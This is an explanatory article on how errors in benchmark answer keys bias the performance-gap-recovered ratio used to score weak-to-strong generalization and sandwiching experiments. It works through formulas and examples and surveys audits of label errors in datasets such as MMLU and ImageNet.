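# How errors in reference labels affect the performance-gap-recovered ratio

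## What does performance gap recovered measure, and where do its reference labels come from?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio that AI safety researchers use to score methods of supervision. It compares the scores of a weak baseline, a strong baseline, and a system that had only weak supervision to learn from or rely on, all on the same task. PGR is the share of the gap between the two baselines that this system closes. It is 0 if the system only matches the weak baseline and 1 if it matches the strong one.

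Interest in the ratio comes from a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards whatever they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But when a model writes a million lines of complicated code that none of the raters can follow, the supervisor is weaker than the model, and some of the feedback will be wrong. It's much less clear whether the model will then learn what the supervisor meant or learn the supervisor's mistakes too.

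### Three training runs

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) simulates that situation with a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. The design needs a dataset, a way of scoring answers and three training runs.

In the first run, the researchers created the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model (training it a little further) on ground-truth labels, the answers that the dataset lists as correct. The weak supervisor's accuracy on a test set is the weak score, w. For the standard language tasks, they split the training data in half, trained the weak supervisor on one half, and had it predict answers for the other half. Those predictions are the weak labels, and many of them are wrong.

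In the second run, a much larger model, the student, trains on the weak labels without access to the ground truth. Its test accuracy is the student score, s. The hope is that the student already has most of what it needs from pretraining, so flawed labels are enough to show it which task to do. But it might just learn to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data that fitted the weak labels perfectly would be exactly as good as its supervisor.

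For the third run the large model trains on ground-truth labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling score, c, and it stands for everything the large model could do on the task if the supervision were good. PGR is then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

If w = 70%, s = 80% and c = 90%, the student gained 10 of the 20 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. The denominator, c − w, is the baseline gap, G. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter model on SciQ, a set of science questions. There, w, s and c were 64.7%, 77.9% and 93.4%, so the plain method recovered 13.2 of 28.7 points, or 46%.

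The ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, one method that Lang and colleagues tried left the student 2.7 points below its GPT-2 supervisor, for a PGR of about −11%. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students only on the weak labels that looked most reliable. One student reached 50.5%, compared with 49.6% for training on the ground truth, and they reported a PGR of 114%.

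Their figure isn't quite PGR, though, because their formula uses the untrained student as its lower baseline instead of the weak teacher. For their largest student on general-knowledge questions, the teacher scored 52.6%, the untrained student 79.4%, the student after plain training on weak labels 86.0% and the student trained on ground truth 87.0%. From these scores, their formula gives 87% recovery, while the original gives 97%. Using error rates instead of accuracies, as theoretical work such as *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) does, leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, errors of 30%, 20% and 10% give (30 − 20)/(30 − 10), which is 0.5 again.

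In the original experiments on 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap with no special method. When the smallest model supervised the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%, but an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised it to nearly 80%. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer. PGR is still a headline metric in 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two human researchers tuned and 0.97 for the best method that a team of AI agents found.

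### Sandwiching

People can also supervise a model without training it, by questioning it and judging its answers. An older experimental design, which Cotra (2021) called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, covers this case. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in both English and French first fine-tune a model to translate, using their own demonstrations and feedback. Then people who know only one of the languages, and perhaps have a dictionary for the other, try to get the model to the same standard by some other process. In another example, the experts are software engineers and the overseers are people who can't code.

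*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. In its design, experts take no part until the end, when they provide the reference against which everyone else is measured. If the task is a multiple-choice test with known answers, the published answers can replace the experts.

Their participants answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam benchmark. They averaged 57.2% correct alone and 75.4% with an unreliable chat assistant. The paper lists a published estimate of 90.0% for experts. PGR had not yet been named, but it can be calculated from these scores by treating the unaided participants as the weak baseline, the assisted participants as the student, and the experts as the ceiling. The result is 18.2/32.8, or about 0.55. On QuALITY, a reading test with stories too long to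 finish in the five minutes allowed, the corresponding scores were 48.6%, 76.8% and 93.5%, which give a PGR of about 0.63.

The judge can be a model too. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of a language model argue for opposing answers to QuALITY questions in front of a third model that couldn't see the story. The judge was right 48% of the time without the debate and 75.6% with it. A judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 62% of the gap.

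These figures are not directly comparable with those from the training experiments because the ceilings are defined differently. One is the score of a model trained on the right answers, another is the score of a model given the full text, and the third is an estimate of what human experts would score.

### Where the reference labels enter

The symbols w, s and c stand for true accuracies, but a study can observe only how often each system's answers match an answer key. The key is a list of answers that papers usually call ground truth.

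The sources of reference labels vary a lot, even within one paper. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues took the labels that came with the datasets and turned each question into true-or-false items, each pairing the question with a candidate answer to be judged correct or incorrect. For chess, the label is the first move of the listed solution to a puzzle from the website Lichess. For the ChatGPT task, it is which of two replies a human labeler preferred. A wrong label is easy to define for a science question but harder to define for a preference, since another labeler might honestly have picked the other reply.

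The conversion to true-or-false items also changes the error rate. Suppose a four-option question has the wrong option marked as correct, and the conversion keeps the marked answer plus one of the other three at random. The item with the marked answer is then mislabeled, and the item with the other option has a one-in-three chance of being mislabeled, because that option may be the correct one. That makes 4/3 wrong labels per two items on average, so a hypothetical dataset with 6% bad questions would become a test with 4% bad items. The key error rate, η, is the share of test items with a wrong reference label, so it depends on what counts as an item.

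The most obvious use of the key is scoring. The three-run design scores all three systems on one test set, so a single wrong label can affect w, s and c at once. Sandwiching studies don't always use the same questions for every score. The participants whom Bowman and colleagues hired answered one sample of 100 MMLU questions without help and a different sample of 100 with it, so each of the two human scores depends on a different set of labels. The expert estimate came from neither sample.

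Reference labels are also used to train the weak supervisor, so some of its errors may come from mistakes in those labels rather than from its small size. If the half of the data it trains on contains mistakes, the weak model can learn them and pass them on to the student through the weak labels. The ceiling model also trains on reference labels, but directly.

These two training routes mostly don't apply to human or prompted judges, since nobody fine-tunes the judge. They can still apply in part. Bowman and colleagues, for example, showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of using the assistant worked. This feedback seems to have had little effect, as average accuracy with the assistant rose by 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

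The last route is the choice of which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to report, which matters because a student's accuracy rises and falls during training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose the checkpoint that agreed best with the weak labels, which is legitimate because a real weak supervisor would have those labels. They also tried choosing by agreement with the ground-truth labels, which they call cheating. This raised PGR by about 10 percentage points over the legitimate choice and by about 15 points over using the final checkpoint. They note that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluation is noisy. Errors in the ground-truth labels would have the same effect, because choosing the checkpoint that agrees best with faulty labels partly selects for agreement with their errors.

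Choosing between methods involves the same kind of selection over a longer period. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. In sandwiching studies, researchers may also select participants this way. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant out of five on each task for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU, against 57% for the others), because the design needs people who lack the relevant knowledge. That's a sensible reason, but the decision relied on scores from the answer key and changed the weak baseline. Khan and colleagues took more care, screening their human judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained themselves.

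Some newer methods also use reference labels in training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues decide which weak labels to trust with a small network trained on labeled examples, which in some experiments come from a different benchmark. Lang and colleagues use questions with known answers from other datasets to train their model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. Errors in those labels would also affect the student score, though probably only slightly.

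### Errors in the weak labels and errors in the key

Errors in the weak labels play a different role from errors in the reference labels. The weak labels are meant to contain errors, which represent the mistakes that human supervisors will make. If the weak supervisor is right 70% of the time, about 30% of its labels are wrong. Researchers study these errors closely, including which kinds a student copies most readily. Burns and colleagues stress that they are harder to deal with than randomly flipped labels, because they depend on the question.

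The design assumes that the answer key has no errors. When the weak supervisor gets a question wrong and the student gets it right, a correct key gives the point only to the student, which is a small success for weak-to-strong generalization. If the key contains the same mistake as the weak label, the supervisor gets the point instead, even though neither model has changed. Nobody would notice this from the scores, because a student that avoids its supervisor's mistake is marked wrong just like a student that makes its own.

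Researchers can reduce label errors by choosing which questions to include. Khan and colleagues kept only questions for which every annotator with unlimited reading time had picked the listed answer and rated it unambiguous. This should make the answer key unusually accurate, but it also limits the study to questions on which careful readers agree, which may not be the ones where oversight is hardest.

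The effect of the remaining errors depends on which questions they fall on. Random key error is unrelated to whether any of the scored systems answers the question correctly. If someone copying a key of 100 answers by hand makes five random mistakes, they are as likely to fall on easy questions as on hard ones, so η is on average 5% both among the questions the weak model gets right and among those it gets wrong. The same holds for the student and the ceiling model.

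Item-dependent key errors are concentrated on items where the scored systems behave differently from usual. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and the key's author wrote Sydney. This mistake is common, which is probably how it got into the key. A weak model may well make it too and get the point, while a strong model answers Canberra and is marked wrong. Five such errors in 100 questions also give η = 5%, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the error rate alone.

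Chess provides an example of the second kind, or something close to one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues looked at training puzzles where their filter had trusted a weak model's move although the dataset marked it as incorrect. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, often rated that move higher than the listed one. The disputed moves made up 4.73% of the puzzles that the filter had kept. When the researchers replaced them with the dataset's answers and trained again, students of all four sizes scored between 0.1 and 1.8 points lower, though the smaller differences could easily be noise. The engine comparison is still decent evidence that the answer key for these puzzles omits some good moves. If the test puzzles, which come from the same collection, have the same flaw, a student that finds a better move than the listed one is marked wrong.

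## Does random error in the answer key change the ratio?

Random errors in the answer key do not change PGR on average. They lower high scores, and the highest scores most, but they shrink the numerator and denominator of PGR by the same factor. A few lines of algebra show this for true-or-false items. The result requires extra assumptions when items have more than two possible answers, or when errors in the key are more common on one kind of item.

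### Two possible answers

Take a system with true accuracy a and a key with error rate η. The system gets a point when it and the key are both right. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because with only two answers available, two wrong answers have to be the same answer. Because random key errors are unrelated to whether the system is right, the system and the key are both right on a share a(1 − η) of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − a)η, which gives

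observed accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = (1 − 2η)a + η

This is a straight line, and w, s and c all pass through the same one. Subtracting one observed score from another removes the constant η. The factor 1 − 2η remains, but it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the ratio:

observed PGR = (1 − 2η)(s − w) / (1 − 2η)(c − w) = (s − w) / (c − w)

With η = 5%, the slope is 0.9 and the constant is 5 points. True scores of 70%, 80% and 90% become 68%, 77% and 86%. The baseline gap shrinks from 20 points to 18 and the student's gain from 10 to 9, so PGR is still 0.5. The same holds for any error rate except 50%. At 50%, the key is no better than coin flips, so every system scores 50% and the ratio is undefined (0/0).

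The setup for random label errors in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) suggests another way to see this. Suppose someone replaces the key's answer on a tenth of the items with the result of a coin flip. Half of the flips land on the right answer, so η is 5%. Every system scores 50% on those items on average, regardless of its accuracy, and keeps its true accuracy on the rest. The coin-flip items therefore add nothing, on average, to the difference between any two systems' scores, so every difference shrinks by a tenth.

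The two-answer case covers all the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, with their true-or-false items.

### More than two answers

With four options, a system and the key can both be wrong and still disagree, and then the system gets no point. Let m be the matching rate, meaning how often the system's answer coincides with the key's on items where both are wrong. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − η)a + ηm(1 − a)

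The standard assumption is that a mistaken key is equally likely to list any of the k − 1 wrong options. The matching rate is then 1/(k − 1) for every system, even one that always picks the same wrong option, because the key's error is random. The line has slope 1 − ηk/(k − 1) and constant η/(k − 1). *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) derives this slope to show when a model can learn from corrupted labels, but the algebra is the same for scoring. For four options and η = 5%, the example scores become 67.0%, 76.3% and 85.7%, and PGR is 9.3/18.7, or 0.5 again.

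Toner and Storkey (*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, 2024) tested the line on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after corrupting 36% of the labels at random. With ten classes and this error rate, the slope should be 0.6. They measured a network's accuracy against both the clean and the corrupted labels after every pass through the training data, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. Because they added the errors themselves, in the way the formula assumes, the result confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about the answer keys of real tests.

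The error cancels as long as m is the same for all three systems, even if m isn't 1/(k − 1). If the answers are long numbers, for example, a wrong answer will hardly ever match a wrong key, so m is about 0 for all three. The example scores then become 66.5%, 76% and 85.5%, and PGR is still 0.5.

This assumption tends to fail on real multiple-choice tests. Test writers choose distractors (the wrong options) to be tempting, and some are much more tempting than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. *Do Large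 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern on a legal benchmark, where the models that miss a question pick the same distractor 87% of the time on average.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty keys rather than shared misconceptions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key listed a different one. On six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But these seven came from a test of more than 12,000 questions, so they can't explain much of the overall pattern.

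If whoever wrote the key also chose the tempting wrong option, as with Sydney in the capital-of-Australia example, m will be well above 1/(k − 1). A high m alone would do no harm, but m probably differs between systems, since Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, as did pairs from the same company. They also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high because they got points for sharing its mistakes, and the effect was larger for some models from the judge's own company.

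Unequal matching rates are a modest problem for PGR when the gap is 20 points and the error rate is 5%. In the running example with η = 5%, suppose the key's errors are still random with respect to who answers correctly, but each system's matching rate m can be anything from 0 to 1. The true PGR is 0.5. The lowest possible observed PGR is 0.44, from scores of 68%, 76% and 86%, and the highest is 0.55, from scores of 66.5%, 77% and 85.5%. The real differences in m are surely smaller than the whole range from 0 to 1.

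The damage can be severe at high error rates. In another of Toner and Storkey's experiments, 42% of the labels were wrong, and mislabelled examples of a given class always got the same wrong label. They trained decision trees of increasing depth on these labels. The tree that scored best against the faulty labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree. The faulty labels did little harm with neural networks trained on the same data, because accuracy against those labels and true accuracy peaked at almost the same time. So the damage depends on the systems as well as on the answer key.

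### Keys that err more often on one class

The key can also be less reliable for one class of answer. For instance, annotators who skim a passage may miss the sentence that makes the answer "yes", and so wrongly mark some "yes" items "no" but rarely the reverse.

Let π be the share of items whose true answer is yes, and let η₁ and η₀ be the key's error rates on the true yes items and the true no items. The two-answer line applies within each class separately, with slopes 1 − 2η₁ and 1 − 2η₀. Overall accuracy therefore weights the yes items by π(1 − 2η₁) and the no items by (1 − π)(1 − 2η₀), instead of by π and 1 − π. The constants still cancel in PGR, but the class with the worse labels counts for less, so PGR moves towards the share of the gap that the student recovered on the other class. If the student recovered the same share in both classes, PGR does not change.

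In an invented example, half the items are truly yes and half are truly no. The key mislabels 10% of the yes items and none of the no items, so η is 5% overall.

| | True accuracy on yes items | True accuracy on no items | True accuracy overall | Accuracy against the key | Balanced accuracy against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | 60% | 80% | 70% | 69% | 68.2% |
| Student | 80% | 80% | 80% | 77% | 77.3% |
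| Ceiling | 90% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 86.4% |
| PGR | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

All of the student's improvement is on the yes items, where the labels are worse, so plain accuracy understates it. If the errors were on the no items instead, the observed PGR would be 10/19, or 0.53.

The last column shows a way out. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on the yes items and its accuracy on the no items, so both classes count equally whatever their sizes. A study can only sort items into classes by looking at the key, which puts some of them in the wrong class. But Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that this leaves a straight line:

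observed balanced accuracy = (1 − α − β) × true balanced accuracy + (α + β)/2

They state the formula for balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, and it has the same form for both. Here α is the share of items listed as yes whose true answer is no, and β is the share of items listed as no whose true answer is yes. These are different from η₁ and η₀. In the example, the key lists 45 items in every 100 as yes, all correctly, and 55 as no, 5 of them wrongly. So α is 0 and β is 5/55, or about 9%, while η₁ is 10%. The slope and the constant are the same for every system, so PGR is correct even if α and β are unknown.

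Menon and colleagues also showed that, among weighted sums of the two classes' error rates, only the equally weighted sum keeps the relationship a straight line for every combination of α and β. This helps the original weak-to-strong experiments, because Burns and colleagues made the two classes roughly equal in size. When the key lists equal numbers of yes and no items, plain accuracy against the key equals balanced accuracy.

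The same holds for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which applies to systems that give each item a score instead of a yes or no. AUC is the probability that a random yes item scores higher than a random no item, with ties counting as half. If you draw one item that the key lists as yes and one that it lists as no, both labels are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the chance that the listed yes item scores higher is then the true AUC. Both labels are wrong with probability αβ, and the chance is then 1 − AUC. Otherwise the two items belong to the same class, so the chance is one half. Weighting each chance by its probability and adding them gives the balanced-accuracy formula again, with AUC in place of balanced accuracy.

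All this assumes the key's errors are random within each class. Neither measure helps if the mislabeled "yes" items are the difficult ones.

### Log loss and squared error

Random key errors don't cancel when researchers compare models by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the listed answer. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, showed that a straight-line relation between measured and true scores is guaranteed only for losses where the penalty for an answer and the penalty for its opposite add up to a constant. Right-or-wrong scoring meets this condition, since one of the two penalties is always 1 and the other 0. Log loss doesn't, because it penalizes a confident model far more than a hesitant one when the label is wrong.

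Random errors in the answer key can change PGR a lot when it is calculated from log loss. Suppose the weak model, the student and the ceiling model give the true answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on every item of a two-answer test. Their log losses are 0.357, 0.105 and 0.010, so PGR is 0.73. Random errors in 5% of the key raise the losses to 0.399, 0.215 and 0.240. The student now looks better than the ceiling, and PGR is 1.15. Accuracy is much safer than log loss when the key contains errors, though it may be a cruder measure.

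Squared error behaves better. On a task such as estimating someone's age from a photograph, a faulty key lists a number that is somewhat off. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, model each listed value as the true value plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². If a system's estimate is off by d and the listed value is off by z, the measured squared error is (d − z)², or d² − 2dz + z². The middle term averages to zero because z is independent of d and has mean zero, and the last term averages to σ². So

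measured squared error = true squared error + σ²

Every system's error rises by the same amount, so the increase cancels in both differences and the gap stays the same size. Dong and colleagues define PGR with true squared errors but use the measured ones in their age-estimation experiment, and under their noise model the two versions agree. The noise doesn't cancel in another measure their paper uses, a plain ratio of two errors with no baseline subtracted. With invented true errors of 4 and 2, and σ² = 4 added to each, that ratio falls from 2 to 8/6, or about 1.3.

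This result depends on the errors having a mean of zero. If the listed ages are two years too high on average, the term −2dz no longer vanishes, and a system that also guesses too high gets an advantage.

### The exact conditions

Errors in the answer key cancel, leaving PGR unchanged, if the change in the student score is the same fraction of the way from the weak baseline's change to the ceiling's change as the student score is from the weak baseline to the ceiling. The only other requirement is that the observed baselines still differ. In the first example, the scores lost 2, 3 and 4 points. The student's loss is halfway between the other two, just as its score of 80% is halfway between 70% and 90%.

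Nobody can check this directly without the true answers, so in practice the case for cancellation has to rest on assumptions about how the errors arose. For accuracy, these assumptions are enough:

- The key has the same error rate for all three scores. This is automatic if all three systems answer the same items. With separate samples of questions, as in Bowman and colleagues' study, it holds only on average.
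- The key is equally likely to be wrong on items that a system gets right and on items that it gets wrong, for each of the three systems.
- With more than two possible answers, the three systems have the same matching rate.
- The ceiling is measured against the key too, because an assumed ceiling of 100% doesn't move when the other scores do.

The requirement that errors be unrelated to correctness is the most doubtful of these, but it can be relaxed a little. Toner and Storkey drop it and assume that a mistaken key is equally likely to give any of the wrong options. The observed accuracy then has an extra term proportional to the covariance between the key's error rate on an item and the system's chance of getting that item right. A positive covariance means that the key errs more often on items the system is more likely to get right, which lowers the system's score. If the covariance is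 the same for all three systems, the extra term is a constant and cancels in the ratio.

Even when every condition holds and the bias cancels, sampling error remains. The formulas describe averages over many possible sets of key errors, but a study has only one set. For example, suppose the three systems really score 70, 80 and 90 on a 100-item true-or-false test, and the key has one mistake, on an item that the weak baseline gets wrong and the other two get right. The observed scores are then 71, 79 and 89, and PGR drops from 0.50 to 0.44. A mistake on a different item could have raised PGR or left it almost unchanged. This chance variation matters more when the baseline gap is smaller.

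## Which errors in the answer key push the ratio up or down?

Errors in the answer key push PGR down when the student answers correctly more often than both baselines on the items the key has wrong, because those correct answers are marked wrong. They push PGR up when the student gives the key's wrong answers more often than both baselines do. When the student falls between the baselines on those items, the direction depends on its exact position between them.

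### A formula for the bias

Take a true-or-false test, and call an item miskeyed if its reference label is wrong. Let d be a system's true accuracy on the miskeyed items alone. With two possible answers, a system gets the point on a miskeyed item exactly when its answer is wrong. It therefore scores 1 − d on those items when it should score d, a difference of 1 − 2d. Miskeyed items make up a share η of the test, and the scoring of the other items is correct, so

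observed accuracy = true accuracy + η(1 − 2d)

A system that is right on all the miskeyed items scores η below its true score, one that is wrong on all of them scores η above it, and one that is right on half of them gets its true score.

Write d_w, d_s and d_c for the weak baseline, the student and the ceiling, and let G_E = d_c − d_w be the baseline gap on the miskeyed items. Putting the three observed scores into the ratio gives

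observed PGR = [(s − w) − 2η(d_s − d_w)] / (G − 2η·G_E)

Now let P be the true PGR on the whole test, and let Q be the true PGR on the miskeyed items alone, which is (d_s − d_w)/G_E. The numerator is then P·G − 2η·Q·G_E. Subtracting P from the observed ratio leaves the bias:

bias = 2η·G_E·(P − Q) / (G − 2η·G_E)

The factor 2η is twice the key error rate because the key scores the miskeyed items backwards. If those items were left out of the scoring, the factor would be η. G_E is the gap between the baselines on the miskeyed items. P − Q is the share of the gap that the student recovers on the whole test minus the share it recovers on the miskeyed items, so there is no bias if the two shares are equal. The denominator is the observed baseline gap, so the same errors cause more bias when that gap is small. If the baselines do equally well on the miskeyed items, Q is undefined, but the longer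 formula still works and gives a bias of −2η(d_s − d_w)/G.

When key errors are random, each system does as well on the miskeyed items as on the whole test. Then G_E = G and Q = P, so the bias is zero, as in the previous section.

When the observed gap is positive, PGR comes out too low if d_s is above d_w + P(d_c − d_w), the point a fraction P of the way from d_w to d_c, and too high if d_s is below it.

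Errors in the answer key change the ratio only when they fall on items where the systems differ, so they can cluster heavily on other items without affecting it. If they fall on items so hard that all three systems are guessing, d is 0.5 for each and no score changes. If they fall on items so easy that all three systems are right, every score drops by η and the differences between scores stay the same.

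### Three examples

These invented examples all have η = 5% and a true PGR of 0.50.

| | True w, s, c | d_w, d_s, d_c | Observed w, s, c | Observed PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 70, 80, 90 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 70, 77, 93 | 0.30 |
| (b) | 86, 88, 90 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 86, 85, 93 | −0.14 |
| (c) | 86, 88, 90 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 88, 88, 86 | 0, with the baselines reversed |

In (a), the ceiling gains 3 points because it makes the same mistake as the key on four-fifths of the miskeyed items, while the student loses 3 because it answers four-fifths of them correctly. G_E is −0.3 and Q is −1, so the bias is −0.045/0.23, or about −0.20. If the student and the ceiling swapped their values of d, the observed scores would be 70, 83 and 87, and PGR would be 0.76.

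Example (b) has the same answer-key errors and the same shifts in points, but the true gap is 4 points instead of 20. The student appears to score below its supervisor, although it actually recovered half the gap.

In (c), the weak baseline shares most of the key's mistakes and gains 2 points, while the ceiling shares almost none of them and loses 4. The correction to the gap, 2η·G_E, is 6 points, which is more than the gap itself, so the ceiling appears to score below the weak baseline. The PGR comes out as 0/−2 = 0, which is meaningless because a student with an observed score one point higher would get −0.5.

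With more than two possible answers, let e be the share of miskeyed items on which the system gives the key's wrong answer. Then

observed accuracy = true accuracy + η(e − d)

On a two-answer test, e is 1 − d and the first formula returns.

### How many reference labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, made the first broad estimate of label error rates, covering ten test sets of images, text and audio. They used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ran from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a set of doodles. For IMDB, a set of film reviews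 with two possible labels, the rate was 2.9%.

Their method can miss many label errors. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it gave an error rate of about 6%. But when experts reviewed a sample of the images it had not flagged, they judged 16% of those to be mislabeled too, which would put the total closer to 20%.

For question answering, the most useful estimate comes from Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, because they sampled questions at random instead of starting from ones that models had missed. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where they could. Based on these checks, an estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Bowman and colleagues drew questions from MMLU for their sandwiching study.

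That 6.49% includes unclear questions, questions with several correct options and questions with none, as well as wrong answers in the key, so it isn't exactly the key's error rate. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions had some error, but only 33% had a wrong listed answer.

The distinction between broken questions and wrong answers matters even more in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer if only the answer was wrong and removed the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise broken. Their counts for the fourteen text benchmarks add up to 310 removed questions (about 10%) and 26 corrected answers (under 1%) out of 3,062 questions.

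The bias formula applies directly only to the 1%, because a broken question has no true answer from which to calculate d. Removing broken questions can still change PGR a lot if the systems differ in how often they happen to match the listed answer.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found a higher rate of label errors, affecting 6% to 21% of the examples in several existing datasets. It too started from examples where models disagreed with the labels. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors.

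The η = 5% used in the examples is therefore a reasonable middle value. But the error rate varies so much between datasets, and even between subjects within MMLU, that a study can't safely assume an average rate for its own test.

### Do the errors fall on hard questions?

Errors in the answer key seem to cluster on hard questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions and used another model to audit part of the answer key. After a second review, the auditing model still flagged the key's answers to 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed. It also flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, but none of the 60 it checked that all twelve had solved. No clinician has yet confirmed these results.

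In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, from three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They blamed the model for only four of the failures. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference solutions or automatic graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

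A question that models fail may be miskeyed rather than hard. A wrong key turns right answers into apparent failures, so miskeyed items are overrepresented among the failures even when the key's errors are random. Suppose a true-or-false key has 5% random errors and a system is truly 90% accurate. The system appears to fail 14% of the items: 9.5% that it really got wrong, and 4.5% that it got right but the key has wrong. Almost a third of its apparent failures are therefore miskeyed, over six times the rate in the whole test. For a system that is truly 70% accurate, the share is 11%.

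Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, using a complete human relabeling of its 50,000 validation images. By that relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The labels were wrong for 28% of the images that a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, missed, and for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group missed. Many of these last images don't seem hard, since for 71% of them at least one classifier named an object that the human annotators also found in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single kind of object that no classifier could name, which is what a designer of hard tests would want.

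Some exam questions with wrong answer keys are easy. Gema and colleagues found that many of the wrong answers in virology belonged to relatively simple questions, such as identifying the description of a pandemic, and they suspect the errors arose when software extracted the questions from a textbook. Such errors should have little effect on PGR, since any reasonably capable system answers correctly and is marked wrong. A very weak baseline may still miss some of these questions and gain slightly when its answer matches the wrong key.

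The medical audit is also consistent with this pattern. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The auditor's objection stood for 59 of these, and in 45 cases the auditor's own answer matched the models' shared answer. If the auditor was right, most of the models lost the same points, which barely affects the differences between them. On the 445 questions where leading models disagreed, the auditor found only four answers in the key that were simply wrong. Its other objections there were mostly that the question was ambiguous or had a second defensible answer.

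However, agreement among models doesn't prove that the key is wrong. A cybersecurity audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key listed another. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 of these questions against sources. It confirmed that the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and judged it correct in 65.4%, so in most cases the models shared a misconception.

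Audits that start from failures also miss a wrong answer in the key if every model used for screening gives that answer, because nobody then looks at the question. Both Vendrow and colleagues and *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic language model report that includes an audit of fifteen benchmark sets, point this out. In cases like example (a), where the strongest system shares the key's mistakes, an audit that used only such systems for screening would miss the errors that favor them.

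### How do weak and strong systems do on the same miskeyed items?

The bias formula requires d for all three systems on the same miskeyed items, but none of the question-answering audits above reports d for both a weak and a strong system.

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 classifiers against both the original and the corrected labels of 1,428 ImageNet images for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label. These scores give e and d directly.

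| Classifier | Gives the corrected label (d) | Gives the original wrong label (e) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early network | 59.0% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-18, a small later network | 82.4% | 6.5% |
| NASNet-large, the best by the original labels | 66.3% | 19.6% |

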